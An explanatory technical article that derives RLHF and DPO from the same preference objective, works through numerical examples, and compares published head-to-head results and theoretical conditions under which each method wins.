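# Why neither RLHF nor DPO wins on every task

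## How RLHF and DPO learn from the same comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use them late in training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions, to move it towards the answers people prefer. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict the judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the predictor scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a separate predictor. Some authors count DPO as a form of RLHF, but "RLHF" here means only the two-stage method.

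RLHF is the older method and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented DPO as a simpler way to solve the same problem and reported that it matched or beat RLHF on the tasks they tried. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that RLHF did better in every comparison they ran. Developers have used both methods. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. The disagreement seems odd because the two methods start from the same data and, in theory, lead to the same model.

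### One preference pair

Both methods learn from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The label records which answer is better, but not by how much. It may come from a person, another language model, or votes on a web forum.

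The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer to prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The policy is therefore a probability distribution over answers, and preference training shifts probability from some answers to others.

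Before they use any pairs, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy should stay fairly close to the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far it has moved. This is the average, over answers the policy produces, of the log of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Multiplying it by a coefficient β gives a penalty, and a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and an unconstrained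 policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### The pair in RLHF

To learn from the student's pair, RLHF needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

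Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If their rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If the reward for $y_c$ is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over the dataset:

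$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the polite reply 1.2 and the rude one 0.7. The gap of 0.5 implies a 62% chance that a judge prefers the polite reply, and the loss is 0.47. A training step widens the gap.

After that the pair has done its work. In the second stage the policy trains on prompts alone, with the aim of maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

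averaged over prompts. This is the RLHF objective: a high reward, minus a charge for leaving the reference model. The two stored replies to the professor play no further part. The policy writes replies of its own, and the reward model scores them, including many unlike anything a judge ever compared.

Ordinary gradient training cannot maximise this objective directly, because the policy's answers are strings of discrete tokens and there is no derivative through the act of sampling them. Reinforcement learning gets round the problem by trying answers out and making the better ones more likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats four steps:

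1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. PPO credits the score to the last token and charges every token its share of the KL penalty, β times the log-ratio between policy and reference model at that token.
3. A value model, a further network about as large as the policy, predicts from each partial answer how much reward is still to come. The reward that actually followed, minus this prediction, is the token's advantage: how much better things went than expected.
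4. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit in the favoured direction, the gradient for that token drops to zero.

The limit keeps a single lucky or unlucky batch from moving the policy too far. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets it at 20% in either direction, a common value in PPO code. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, so PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy during training.

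Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the value model. As Lambert explains, this saves the memory that a value model would occupy and avoids the difficulty of training one well. Instead, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the others. If four replies to the student score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the group average is 1 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage, whereas PPO estimates one for each token. GRPO needs more samples per prompt because it calculates each answer's advantage relative to the rest of the group. It also usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards. In RLHF, PPO and GRPO optimize the same objective using the same reward model.

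### The pair in DPO

DPO starts from an earlier result that gives a formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for any fixed reward.

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. It is the best because the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

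Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to more than 99.99%.

The formula is no use as a recipe, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes more than $10^{510}$ different answers of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore read the formula backwards. Write $h^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer under the best policy, that is, $\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

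$$r(x, y) = \beta \, h^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \beta \, \big(h^*(y_c) - h^*(y_r)\big)$$

In the toy case with β = 1, the log-ratios of the two answers are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. The true rewards were 1 and 0. Each log-ratio is lower than the true reward by 0.62, which is log Z, so the difference between the two log-ratios is still 1, as expected.

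The last step replaces the unknown best policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), and puts the gap into the reward-model loss. With $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer under $\pi_\theta$, the result is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, h_\theta(y_c) - \beta \, h_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

DPO uses the same loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, but replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward. This is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A policy trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, and one can compute its score for any answer from these two probabilities.

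Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit rewards can capture any preferences that a separate reward model can. Two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Every set of rewards that are equivalent in this way includes one that some policy can express as an implicit reward. But the theorem covers all possible policies, and a network of a given size can represent only some of them.

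### One update in numbers

Return to the student's pair and set β = 0.1. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that some steps later the log-ratio is +2 for the polite reply and −3 for the rude one. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the polite reply, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rude one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and

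$$\text{margin} = 0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$$

The margin, prediction and loss are the same as in the reward-model example above. In RLHF, the next gradient step changes the reward model, which affects the policy later and indirectly. In DPO, the step changes the policy immediately, raising the log-probability of the polite reply and lowering that of the rude one.

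The size of the step depends on how wrong the current ranking is. Apart from the factor β, the step's weight is σ(−margin), which was 0.5 at the start and is 0.38 now. If the policy ranked a pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the weight would be 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

The arithmetic also shows what β does in DPO, which has no separate penalty term. To predict the label with 90% confidence, the policy needs a margin of 2.2. That requires a difference of 22 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, and 220 at β = 0.01, the value Ivison and colleagues settled on. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss levels off. The loss depends only on the difference, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though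 with a log-ratio of −1 the policy is less likely than the reference model to write the polite reply.

### What each method consumes

Both methods need the same labels. They differ in almost everything else they use.

| | RLHF with PPO | RLHF with GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | To train the reward model | To train the reward model | To train the policy |
| Other prompts | Optional, without labels | Optional, without labels | None |
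| New answers during training | At least one per prompt | A group per prompt | None |
| Models besides the policy | Reference, reward, value | Reference, reward | Reference |
| Training stages after SFT | Two | Two | One |

DPO can use even less memory than the table suggests. The answers are fixed before training begins, so a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities for them once, store the results, and remove the reference model. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory in half.

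Most of the extra training time in RLHF goes to generating new answers. In the PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, this sampling took more than 95% of the training time. They used a policy with 13 billion parameters and about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers rated by GPT-4. Training the reward model took roughly 10 hours and PPO another 3 days, compared with 9 hours for DPO. RLHF therefore took about nine times as long, but the ratio is rough because they ran PPO on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 chips and don't report whether DPO ran on a 256-size or 128-size pod.

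RLHF can train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers, and it gets feedback on the answers the policy gives now, whereas DPO gets feedback only on the answers in its dataset. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both answers in every pair, so the data match the policy at the start of training. But developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch.

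Iterative or online DPO lies between the two methods. The current policy generates new answers, and a reward model, a judge or an automatic test labels them. DPO then trains the policy on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. This approach keeps DPO's loss and needs no value model, but it uses compute for sampling and needs a source of labels throughout training.

### When both methods lead to the same policy

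The derivation of DPO gives it the same optimum as RLHF, for a given β and reference model, under three assumptions:

- Data: the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there are unlimited pairs that cover all the answers a policy might give.
- Optimisation: every training stage reaches the exact optimum of its loss or objective.
- Models: the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the best policy for that reward.

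Given all of these, the reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning then finds $\pi^*$. DPO finds $\pi^*$ in a single stage, because $\pi^*$ is the only policy whose implicit reward matches the true reward up to such a constant, and therefore the only one that minimises DPO's loss.

The Bradley-Terry part of the data assumption can fail even when every judge is consistent. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank the same three answers consistently, but in different orders. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these pooled preferences. RLHF and DPO both fit the Bradley-Terry model, so this failure does not by itself favour either.

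RLHF relies on the other assumptions for both its reward model and its policy, while DPO relies on them only for its policy. Xu and colleagues show that when coverage fails because the pairs leave some answers out, policies that RLHF would never produce can minimize DPO's loss. A real training run has perhaps tens of thousands of pairs, stops long before an exact optimum and uses networks of limited size, so none of the three assumptions holds exactly.

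## What the head-to-head comparisons found

None of these assumptions holds exactly, so only experiments can show which method produces the better model, and the published experiments conflict. Rafailov and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2023, on models that are now outdated. Xu and colleagues responded in 2024 with larger models and a carefully tuned PPO. That same year, Ivison and colleagues trained models with both methods on identical preference pairs and found that PPO did slightly better on average. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues tested seventeen algorithms in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025) and did not place PPO among the best. A few studies from 2026 compare DPO with reinforcement learning on newer models, but they don't repeat the original experiments.

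### Sentiment and summaries

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew. GPT-2-large, a 2019 OpenAI model, had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward and determined which of two continuations was better. The researchers varied how tightly each method held the policy to the reference model and measured the average reward and the KL divergence after every 100 training steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

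That version of PPO should have been very hard to beat, because it was trained to find $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest possible average true reward at its KL divergence. DPO's lead therefore means that the PPO runs fell short of that optimum. The experiment is evidence of how well one team could run PPO in 2023, and a better-tuned run might have closed the gap.

The next task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset and human judgments of earlier summaries. The policy was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones that people had written, and the win rate was the share of prompts on which it preferred the model's summary. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J, while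 DPO's fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues also tested the two policies on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36% of the time against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

Whether DPO or PPO leads at summarising Reddit posts depends on the judge and the prompt. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt about conciseness for their main results because it matched human judgments more closely. But people agreed with one another on only 65% of these pairs.

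Spangher and colleagues returned to the Reddit task with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, and DPO again beat PPO. They measured how often each trained policy beat the SFT model on 200 prompts. The win rates below are for summaries and dialogue, scored by a 2B and a 7B reward model.

| Algorithm | Summaries, 2B scorer | Summaries, 7B scorer | Dialogue, 2B scorer | Dialogue, 7B scorer |
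|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 64% | 68% | 52% | 58% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. IPO is related to DPO but uses a squared loss, and Best-of-N here means training the policy to imitate the best of several sampled answers. Spangher and colleagues describe every algorithm in the table except PPO as consistently top-performing. That overstates IPO's performance, because it lost to the SFT model on dialogue with the 2B scorer.

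PPO does badly here, but REINFORCE and GRPO, which are also RLHF methods that train the policy on a reward model's scores, roughly tie with DPO. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gaps of 3 and 4 points between GRPO and DPO under the 2B scorer are well within the noise. PPO's deficits of 8 and 10 points suggest a real difference but don't establish one. The study used online DPO, so its results can't show how DPO on a fixed dataset would have done.

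The study's main strength is its search over settings, with more than 3,500 training runs. The grid for each algorithm covered three learning rates, three weights on the KL penalty and, in most cases, three values of one other setting, which for PPO was the sampling temperature. The grid left out PPO's batch size, which Xu and colleagues found to matter a great deal. The best learning rate was usually 10⁻⁷, the lowest on the grid, so lower values might have done better. DPO's best run on summaries with the reward model had β = 0. In the standard DPO loss, every policy would have the same loss at β = 0 and the model could not learn, so β must play a different role in the study's implementation.

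### Dialogue

Head-to-head studies of RLHF and DPO disagree most clearly when they use Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains about 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on this dataset. For comparison, they tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. They instead sampled 128 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did as well as this method or better. They treated the method as roughly equal to PPO because of the results on summaries and because both optimise the same reward. The original paper's dialogue result therefore compares DPO with best-of-128 sampling, not directly with PPO.

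Xu and colleagues trained PPO on HH-RLHF, starting from Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer on 42% of prompts and the DPO model's on 30%, and called the rest ties. A reward model not used in training ranked them in the same order, with average scores of 0.718 for PPO, 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the SFT model. Iterative DPO came closer to PPO, scoring 0.678 and losing to it by 28% to 36%. But PPO's advantage over DPO almost disappeared when GPT-4 compared each model with the chosen answers in the dataset. PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still relies on GPT-4's direct comparison of PPO and DPO as evidence that PPO does better.

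Spangher and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset, with a win rate over the SFT model of 67% for DPO and 57% for PPO. Their DPO trained on fresh answers, but that can't fully explain the difference, because in Xu and colleagues' experiment PPO also beat DPO repeated on fresh answers. The two studies also differ in the size of the policy, the reward model, PPO's settings and the judge, so it's unclear which differences reversed the order.

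In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) held more of this constant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts from real ChatGPT users and used the same reward model to score answers for online DPO and GRPO. With an older version of GPT-4 as judge, online DPO had a win rate of 83% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and GRPO had 75%. With the same judge, online DPO also led on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, by 62.8 to 59.1. When GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard instead, GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4. Offline DPO scored about 39 with either judge, far behind both.

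In a July 2026 experiment on HH-RLHF prompts, whether DPO or ordinary reinforcement learning did better depended on the starting model. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used both as baselines for their own method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each trained policy against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When training began from that Instruct model, reinforcement learning won 72.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, and DPO won 46.9%. When training began from a version already fine-tuned on answers by GPT-5.1, DPO won 82.0% and reinforcement learning won 73.8%.

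The fine-tuned version won 79.0% before any further training, so reinforcement learning had made it worse. The two baselines also learned from different signals, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. DPO learned to prefer GPT-5.1's answers to the policy's own, while reinforcement learning maximised another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment does show that changing the starting point can reverse their ranking while the signals stay the same.

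### Code and mathematics

PPO's largest wins are in programming. Xu and colleagues used two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests, and gave PPO a verifiable reward. On APPS, a program that passed all the tests scored 10 and any other program scored 0. They used no learned reward model, so these experiments compare DPO with reinforcement learning but not with RLHF.

APPS has no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem, labelled them using the tests and trained with iterative DPO. Where no program passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. The figures below are the percentages of introductory, interview and competition problems, in that order, solved within five attempts.

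| Code Llama size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

PPO beats iterative DPO in every cell of the table. But the abstract's broader claim, that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases", doesn't hold against the SFT model at 7B, which is slightly better than PPO at all three levels. One could defend the claim by treating SFT as a starting point rather than a rival, but PPO training still gained nothing at 7B, and its benefit grew with model size.

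CodeContests is harder. Each model, based on Code Llama 34B, generated 1,000 programs per problem. Ten were chosen using the public tests and then run on hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO 0.0%. AlphaCode, an earlier and larger system from DeepMind, solved 16.4%. After one epoch of training, the DPO model was producing many meaningless code fragments.

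SFT alone reached 15.2%, so DPO's score of zero means that its training destroyed an ability that models of this kind already have. DPO learned from the correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, while PPO learned from programs it had written itself. The result shows that this DPO run failed badly, but it is weak evidence about how far apart the two methods are when both work. It also contrasts with the sentiment experiment, where PPO had the same access to the true reward but lost to DPO.

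Ivison and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller gap in coding when the reward comes from a learned model. They trained their 13B policy with each method on each of five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO led by an average of 2.9 points in coding, its largest lead in any area they report. But *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares DPO and PPO in eight categories on three families of small models, reports that DPO leads in coding in all three families. No other category has the same leader in all three. DPO's margin for Llama-3.2-3B is only 5.15 to 5.05, and for SmolLM-3B both methods score well below the untrained model.

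In mathematics, the result depends on the test. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using the same code and learning rate for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1%. Three runs of each varied by only about half a point, so the gap is real for this set-up. Plain SFT reached 54.4%, so much of the gap came from DPO scoring below SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, at 34.0% to 32.5%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.5B models scored 26.6% with GRPO and 26.5% with DPO.

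DPO in Li's experiment trained on fixed pairs. The difference shrinks when DPO trains on fresh answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on all three tests.

### Safety and truthfulness

PPO also beat DPO on safety in two comparisons. Ivison and colleagues found it 2.3 points ahead on their safety benchmarks. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and marked the safer answer as preferred unless both were safe. Models trained from Llama 2 7B gave safe answers 99.5% of the time with PPO and 95.8% with DPO.

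Iterative DPO scored 99.9% on safety with Llama 2. With the older Llama 1 it scored 100.0%, against 98.6% for PPO, and it also did better on a separate measure of harm. This is a second exception to "all cases". PPO was more helpful on this dataset. With Llama 1, it scored +0.66 for helpfulness and iterative DPO scored −2.79, on a scale where zero is the dataset's own published model. A model can be very safe by being of little use, so the safety and helpfulness scores should be read together.

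The choice of training pairs matters here too. The DPO model in the Llama 2 comparison, trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe, scored −2.86 for helpfulness. Another DPO model in the same paper kept those pairs and scored +2.46, above the +1.69 of the PPO model in the comparison, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO with extra fine-tuning on safe answers did better than either on both helpfulness and safety, at +4.47 and 99.6%.

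In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat PPO on truthfulness by an average of 2.5 points, almost as much as PPO's lead in coding. Both methods trained on the same preference pairs, so a difference in data can't explain why PPO was ahead in coding but behind on truthfulness.

### From task scores to an overall winner

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across all their benchmarks. This is probably the fairest single number in the older literature, because both methods were trained on the same preference pairs. The average is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. On this evidence, a developer who cares mainly about code would choose PPO, and one who cares mainly about truthfulness would choose DPO.

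Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, reported in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points. The resulting models scored highly on AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", which is a reason not to rely on that benchmark alone.

Results on newer models are also mixed. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, PPO has the higher average for SmolLM-3B, by 4.94 to 4.70, and DPO has the higher average for Llama-3.2-3B, by 6.45 to 6.23. In the third model family, DPO leads by 0.02. For SmolLM-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the lower-scoring method did worse than the model before preference training.

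The table below sets the main results side by side. "Reward" is the signal that the reinforcement learning side trained on.

| Task | Comparison | Winner | Margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Rafailov and colleagues | DPO over PPO | Higher reward at every KL divergence | Learned model; also the true classifier |
| Reddit summaries | Rafailov and colleagues | DPO over PPO | 61% to 57% against human summaries | Learned model |
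| Reddit summaries | Spangher and colleagues | Online DPO over PPO | 62% to 54% against SFT, 2B scorer | Learned model |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | Xu and colleagues | PPO over DPO | 42% to 30%, with 28% ties | Learned model |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | Spangher and colleagues | Online DPO over PPO | 67% to 57% against SFT, 2B scorer | Learned model |
| HH-RLHF prompts, from Instruct | Wiliński and colleagues | Reinforcement learning over DPO | 72.4% to 46.9% against Instruct | Another model's scores |
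| HH-RLHF prompts, after SFT | Wiliński and colleagues | DPO over reinforcement learning | 82.0% to 73.8% against Instruct | Another model's scores |
| APPS, introductory, 34B | Xu and colleagues | PPO over iterative DPO | 44.4% to 34.2% | Program tests |
| CodeContests, 34B | Xu and colleagues | PPO over iterative DPO | 22.4% to 3.2% | Program tests |
| Coding benchmarks | Ivison and colleagues | PPO over DPO | 2.9 points | Learned model |
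| GSM8K, 1.5B | Li | GRPO over DPO | 58.0% to 49.1% | Answer check |
| MATH, 1.5B | Li | Tie between GRPO and DPO | 0.1 points | Answer check, on GSM8K |
| SafeRLHF safety, Llama 1 | Xu and colleagues | Iterative DPO over PPO | 100.0% to 98.6% | Learned model |
| SafeRLHF helpfulness, Llama 1 | Xu and colleagues | PPO over iterative DPO | +0.66 to −2.79 | Learned model |
| Safety benchmarks | Ivison and colleagues | PPO over DPO | 2.3 points | Learned model |
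| Truthfulness | Ivison and colleagues | DPO over PPO | 2.5 points | Learned model |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | Ivison and colleagues | PPO over DPO | 0.7 points | Learned model |

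## When theory predicts that one method will beat the other

The winner in this table changes from task to task, and noise or tuning might explain some of the changes. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, offer a more systematic explanation, based on what each model can represent. They keep the ideal assumptions about data and optimisation, with pairs sampled from the reference model, and drop only the assumption that each model can represent its target. The reward model's target is the true reward, and the policy's target is $\pi^*$. A model is misspecified, or "too weak", if no setting of its parameters reproduces its target.

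Shi and colleagues score the final policy on the RLHF objective with the true reward in it. Their results give four cases:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | The methods tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy is too weak | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

The tie follows from the derivation of DPO. Online DPO can't improve on the shared optimum, but it can follow a path towards it similar to RLHF's. Shi and colleagues show this for a sampling rule called PILAF. It mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from two altered versions of that policy, one closer to the reference model and one further away. Under this rule, online DPO's gradient approximates that of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse when the rewards are large or the implicit rewards are still far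 from the true ones.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) disputes the claim that the two methods tie. According to its main theorem, they share an objective only if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. This condition can easily fail. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 8 lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, perhaps because the chosen answer is longer. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy reduces that difference by 0.5/0.1 = 5, leaving it at 3, so it still produces the rejected answer more often.

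But this doesn't break the tie under the assumptions above. With a reward gap of 0.5, judges prefer the better answer 62% of the time. Averaged over those labels, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 0.5, which again closes exactly 5 of the 8. The objection matters when the data are limited and each pair has a single label, because the loss then keeps falling as the policy widens the gap, without reaching a minimum.

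### When only the policy is too weak

To show that RLHF can be strictly better, Shi and colleagues use a prompt with just three answers, A, B and C. The true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, β is 1, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable quantity $x$, between −4 and 4, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$A: e^{x/2}, \qquad B: e^{-x/2}, \qquad C: 1$$

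The ideal policy would split nearly all its probability between A and B. This policy can't do that, because it can make A more likely than C only by making B less likely than C.

RLHF learns the true rewards and then looks for the best available policy. Since A and B are equally good, giving up one of them lowers the score only a little. At $x = 4$ the policy writes A 87% of the time and C only 12% of the time, and it scores 9.9 on the objective. The mirror-image policy at $x = -4$ gets the same score.

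DPO stays at $x = 0$, the reference model, which scores 8.0. Pairs in which A beats C push $x$ up as hard as pairs in which B beats C push it down. Labels for A against B are split evenly, which also favours $x = 0$. Larger rewards don't change this balance. DPO's loss penalises the policy for ranking A above B, even though that mistake doesn't reduce the reward, and it can't trade a harmless mistake for a useful gain.

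Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with PILAF also settles at $x = 0$, even though it gets true preference labels for every new pair of answers. If $x$ rises above zero, the policy implies that A should usually beat B, but the new labels still favor A and B equally often. Training on those labels pulls $x$ back toward zero. The proof covers one artificial example and one sampling rule, so it shows only that online DPO can fail to close the gap.

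### When only the reward model is too weak

The same three answers can also show DPO beating RLHF. Suppose the policy can now express any probabilities, but the reward model must give C the average of its scores for A and B. The reward model can then score A above C only by scoring B below C. The same training pressures that kept DPO's policy from changing now act on the reward model, so its best fit gives all three answers the same score. Since no answer earns more reward than another, the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference model, and RLHF still produces C a third of the time.

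DPO has no separate reward model that could introduce errors. It fits the policy directly to the preferences and reaches $\pi^*$. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\pi^*$ produces C about three times in a million.

Developers have often used reward models smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But relative size doesn't determine which model is too weak, because the two must learn different things.

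### When both are too weak

The methods also tie when neither the reward model nor the policy can represent its target, provided the two can express exactly the same set of rewards. Both methods then minimize the same loss over the same set, so they learn the same imperfect reward. DPO's policy is already the best one for that reward, and RLHF finds the same policy by running reinforcement learning on its reward model.

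Online DPO can beat both in this situation. Shi and colleagues reuse the policy with one adjustable quantity, $x$, but change the true rewards to 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C. When pairs come from the reference model, B appears as often as the others, and the pairs in which B beats C keep $x$ at about 1.5. The policy then produces A 59% of the time and scores 15.6. Online DPO samples pairs from the current policy, so B becomes rare as A becomes common. The pairs that limited $x$ therefore disappear from the data, and $x$ rises to its limit of 4. The policy then produces A 87% of the time and scores 20.3.

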